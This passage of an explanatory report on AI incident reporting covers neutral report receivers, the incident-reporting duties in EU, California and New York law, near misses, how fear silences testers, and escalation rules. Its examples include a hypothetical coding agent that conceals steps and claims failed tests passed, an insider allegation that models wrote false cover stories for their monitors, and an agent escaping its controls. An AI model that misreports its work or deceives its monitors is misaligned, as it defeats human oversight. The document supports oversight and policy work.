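### Which features would work for AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended both whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm from AI models in use. It argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems such a system uncovered. It took no position on particular bills.

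A channel for people to report problems is worth having even where software monitors everything. In the cloud-service study cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers only incidents somebody noticed in one kind of service, so it can't show what share of deceptive behaviour people would catch. But it suggests that a developer relying only on automated monitoring would learn of some problems late or never. Signs of trouble are also scattered among developers, cloud providers and customers, and no single organisation sees them all.

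Having a neutral party receive reports should work well for AI. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most hazards first and have the least reason to report them. An employee who distrusts her managers and a company that distrusts its regulator might both be willing to write to a third party. Grouping reports of the same event, phoning the sender and publishing the replies would also work for AI.

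Immunity for AI researchers would need to work differently from the FAA's immunity for pilots. A pilot fears losing her licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. An AI researcher mostly fears losing her job or being sued for revealing secrets, and a regulator can't remove those fears simply by promising not to fine her.

AI testers are also harder to anonymize than pilots. Thousands of pilots fly into Los Angeles, but if only five people tested the coding agent, deleting the tester's name hides very little. Removing more detail protects her better but makes the report less useful. Until 1995, NASA deleted even the make and model of the aircraft from its database. The equivalent detail for an AI system is the model version, and a warning is almost useless without it.

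NASA's practice of destroying the original report would be a mistake for AI, because investigators need the session logs to reproduce the behaviour. The receiver could delete the sender's identity and keep a redacted copy of the logs. NASA also cannot easily tell individual senders the outcome, because it no longer knows who they are. A receiver of AI reports could give each sender a numbered receipt for checking what happened to the report.

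### What the law makes reportable

Three laws require developers to report certain AI incidents to an authority. The table gives the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general models | Developers of frontier models |
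| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | The same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
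| Start date | August 2026 in the original Act | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some products and August 2028 for others, so providers have to check which date now applies to their systems. Article 55 sets a separate duty for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Mengesha and colleagues note that this duty applies to the companies that provide such models but not to those that deploy them.

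New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect. An earlier version tied reports to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which uses California's definition, on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, points out that New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that spends two months deciding whether a model deceived it could still report on time.

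Nearly all of these duties depend on harm that has already happened. The main exception is California's clause on deception, which New York copied. A developer must report a model that deceives it only if all of these are true:

- The model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- The way it did so showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

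The coding agent's behaviour would not meet this test even if the concealment were certain. It may have misled a customer's tester about a folder of test files, but that is not an attempt to escape its developer's monitoring and is very unlikely to raise the risk of a catastrophe. The organisation testing the agent also has no duty to report under the California or New York laws, because it did not develop the model. The Act's list of high-risk uses probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

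Most of the other vague warnings discussed so far would not be reportable either. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had nothing reportable, and neither did the users who complained about Claude Code. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could qualify in California only as deception of the developer or as harm from a catastrophic risk. The closest match is the claim by insiders in November 2026 that some models had written false cover stories for their monitors. Whether a company must report that depends on whether the models did it in a test meant to provoke it and on how much it raised the risk, and the company is the first to judge both.

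A legal duty to report can reasonably have a high threshold, because a regulator that received every uneasy remark would struggle to find the emergencies. But overseers can learn very little about a model from the absence of a legal report. They may not hear about even reportable incidents, because the authorities have no general duty to publish individual reports.

New York also requires large developers to send a new state office a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This could bring some doubts to a regulator before any harm occurs, if the developer has written them down. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, but IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, notes that a report must include the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. Somebody with only a vague warning would have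 trouble giving those reasons.

### Near misses

Suppose the coding agent writes that all tests passed when two had failed, and a reviewer notices before the software reaches a customer. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Investigators can learn almost as much from a near miss as from an accident, without anyone being hurt. Another example is the 1974 airline flight that narrowly missed the mountain.

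Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses from AI. Part of the problem is that definitions differ. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, but the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, and the EU's mostly does too. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require near-miss reporting, although aviation, banking and the chemical industry have precedents for using near misses.

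Supporters of making such reports compulsory argue that problems that look trivial one at a time can be serious in total. Opponents worry about the work of sending and reading them. AI agents make that workload worse because they perform so many tasks. If an agent that handles a million tasks a day makes a harmless slip in one task out of 1,000, compulsory reporting would produce 1,000 reports a day, more than twice the number NASA handled per working day in 2023.

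It seems best to require reports of a few kinds of near miss and leave the rest voluntary. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating some events whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. These are rare enough to report individually. A monthly count of common slips, given with the number of tasks, would be more useful than thousands of separate forms.

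### What fear does to silence

Testers' silence offers an overseer some reassurance, but only if they would have reported a problem. Suppose five testers independently try a new build with a 2% chance of concealing steps. As before, each would report a build that conceals steps with probability 30% and a sound one with probability 10%. If all five are silent, the probability that the build conceals steps falls to 0.6%.

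Suppose the testers have seen a colleague punished for complaining and withhold two of every three reports they would otherwise have made. The chances fall to 10% and 3.3%, and the same silence lowers the probability only to 1.4%. If the testers are too frightened to report anything, it stays at 2%. An overseer who does not know about the fear cannot tell these three cases apart, because no reports arrive in any of them.

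In this example, each report that arrives still has a likelihood ratio of 3, because fear removed true and false warnings in the same proportion. But if people feel safe reporting trivial problems and afraid to report embarrassing ones, the true warnings could disappear first. A tester's chance of reporting might then be 10% whether or not the agent conceals steps, and the overseer would learn nothing about concealment from her reports or her silence.

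Staff surveys and planted faults can help to detect this. If an organisation gives testers a build with an obvious fault and nobody mentions it, the testers may have missed it or chosen not to report it. Either way, their silence about other builds deserves less weight.

### Whistleblower protection and the dismissals at OpenAI

SB 53 forbids frontier developers in California from retaliating against employees who report concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal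 channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The monthly update is a good rule, because people who hear nothing back may reasonably decide that reporting is pointless. But the protection is narrow, and doesn't cover the tester of the coding agent because she works for a customer. A developer's employee who thinks only that a model "feels off" might struggle to show a specific and substantial danger. Other employment laws may still protect such people. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, although earlier drafts had it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

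On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

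The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders don't have the messages to METR or the full investigation findings, so they can't tell which account is more accurate. Both could be partly true, since someone can raise a real safety concern in a way that breaks a reasonable rule on confidential information. SB 53 may not resolve the dispute either, because the recipients it lists don't include outside evaluators.

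The effect on later warnings depends less on who was right than on what the remaining staff believe. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who is unsure what she may tell METR now has a reason to say less. If METR hears of no problems at OpenAI, an overseer should therefore find that somewhat less reassuring than before, at least until there is evidence that staff still speak freely. The three researchers have an interest in claiming that their dismissal frightened others, but the claim is plausible even without their word. A written rule about what staff may share with an evaluator, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would help both the company and its employees.

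### Rules to set before a warning arrives

Deciding who will respond, and how soon, is hard in the middle of a crisis. After the Washington collision, the rules called for testing the controllers for alcohol within two hours if possible. The FAA's procedure made the decision to test depend on a management teleconference, and officials took almost three and a half hours to decide that three people needed tests. By then the three had left. They took drug tests 18 to 20 hours after the crash but never took alcohol tests. Homendy recommended letting a supervisor on site decide without waiting for an investigation or approval.

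Evidence about an AI agent can disappear just as quickly. The organisation testing the coding agent might adopt rules like these:

| What has happened | Response | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning arrives | Save the logs and files, and send a numbered receipt | Whoever receives it | The same day |
| The warning could be true and serious | Supervise the agent, or write down why not | A named safety officer | Two working days |
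| The probability of concealment passes 27% | Withdraw the agent, or write down why not | The head of the safety board | One working day |
| Someone confirms that the agent has escaped its controls | Stop it, then investigate and check the legal duties | Anyone on duty | At once |

The rules should also specify what happens if a deadline passes without an answer. For the second row, supervision is a sensible default. Its burden is 0.2 units over six months, or about 0.008 a week. At the 5.8% probability that followed the tester's first report, a week of supervision prevents about 0.016 units of harm if the harm builds up evenly. OpenAI's later rule of pausing for severe alerts after 30 minutes is similar. Such a default might have helped with the alert OpenAI left unresolved in June 2026.

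Escalation rules need room for cases nobody foresaw. Gomez and colleagues tested their own escalation criteria on an allegation that OpenAI had failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded the case because the AI had not caused the attack and was only a possible way of detecting it. A named person with the authority to escalate reports that fit no category could catch cases like this.

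Easy reporting can also flood overseers with warnings, often without anyone intending it. Researchers cited by Homendy estimate that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts given to air traffic controllers are a nuisance, and every alert looks the same however severe the danger. The NTSB recommended making severe ones look or sound different. An overseer can similarly have one person sort incoming warnings by seriousness, and can merge copies of the same story before anyone counts them.

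Some reports will be malicious. If every report triggered a new week of supervision, a competitor could keep the agent supervised indefinitely by writing once a week. A repeated claim should therefore trigger another week only if it contains new information. AI models can also write thousands of detailed, varied and false reports in an afternoon, so detail is weaker evidence than it used to be unless someone can check it, for example by matching a session number to the logs.

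A neutral receiver can also help because it can phone the sender before removing the name. Refusing all anonymous reports would stop some malicious ones, but it would also silence the people with the most to lose. It is better to accept them and require more evidence before taking any step that is expensive or hard to reverse. People who knowingly lie should lose their protection, as pilots who deliberately break rules do, but people who are sincerely wrong should keep it, since most vague warnings will turn out to be wrong and the organisation still needs to hear them.
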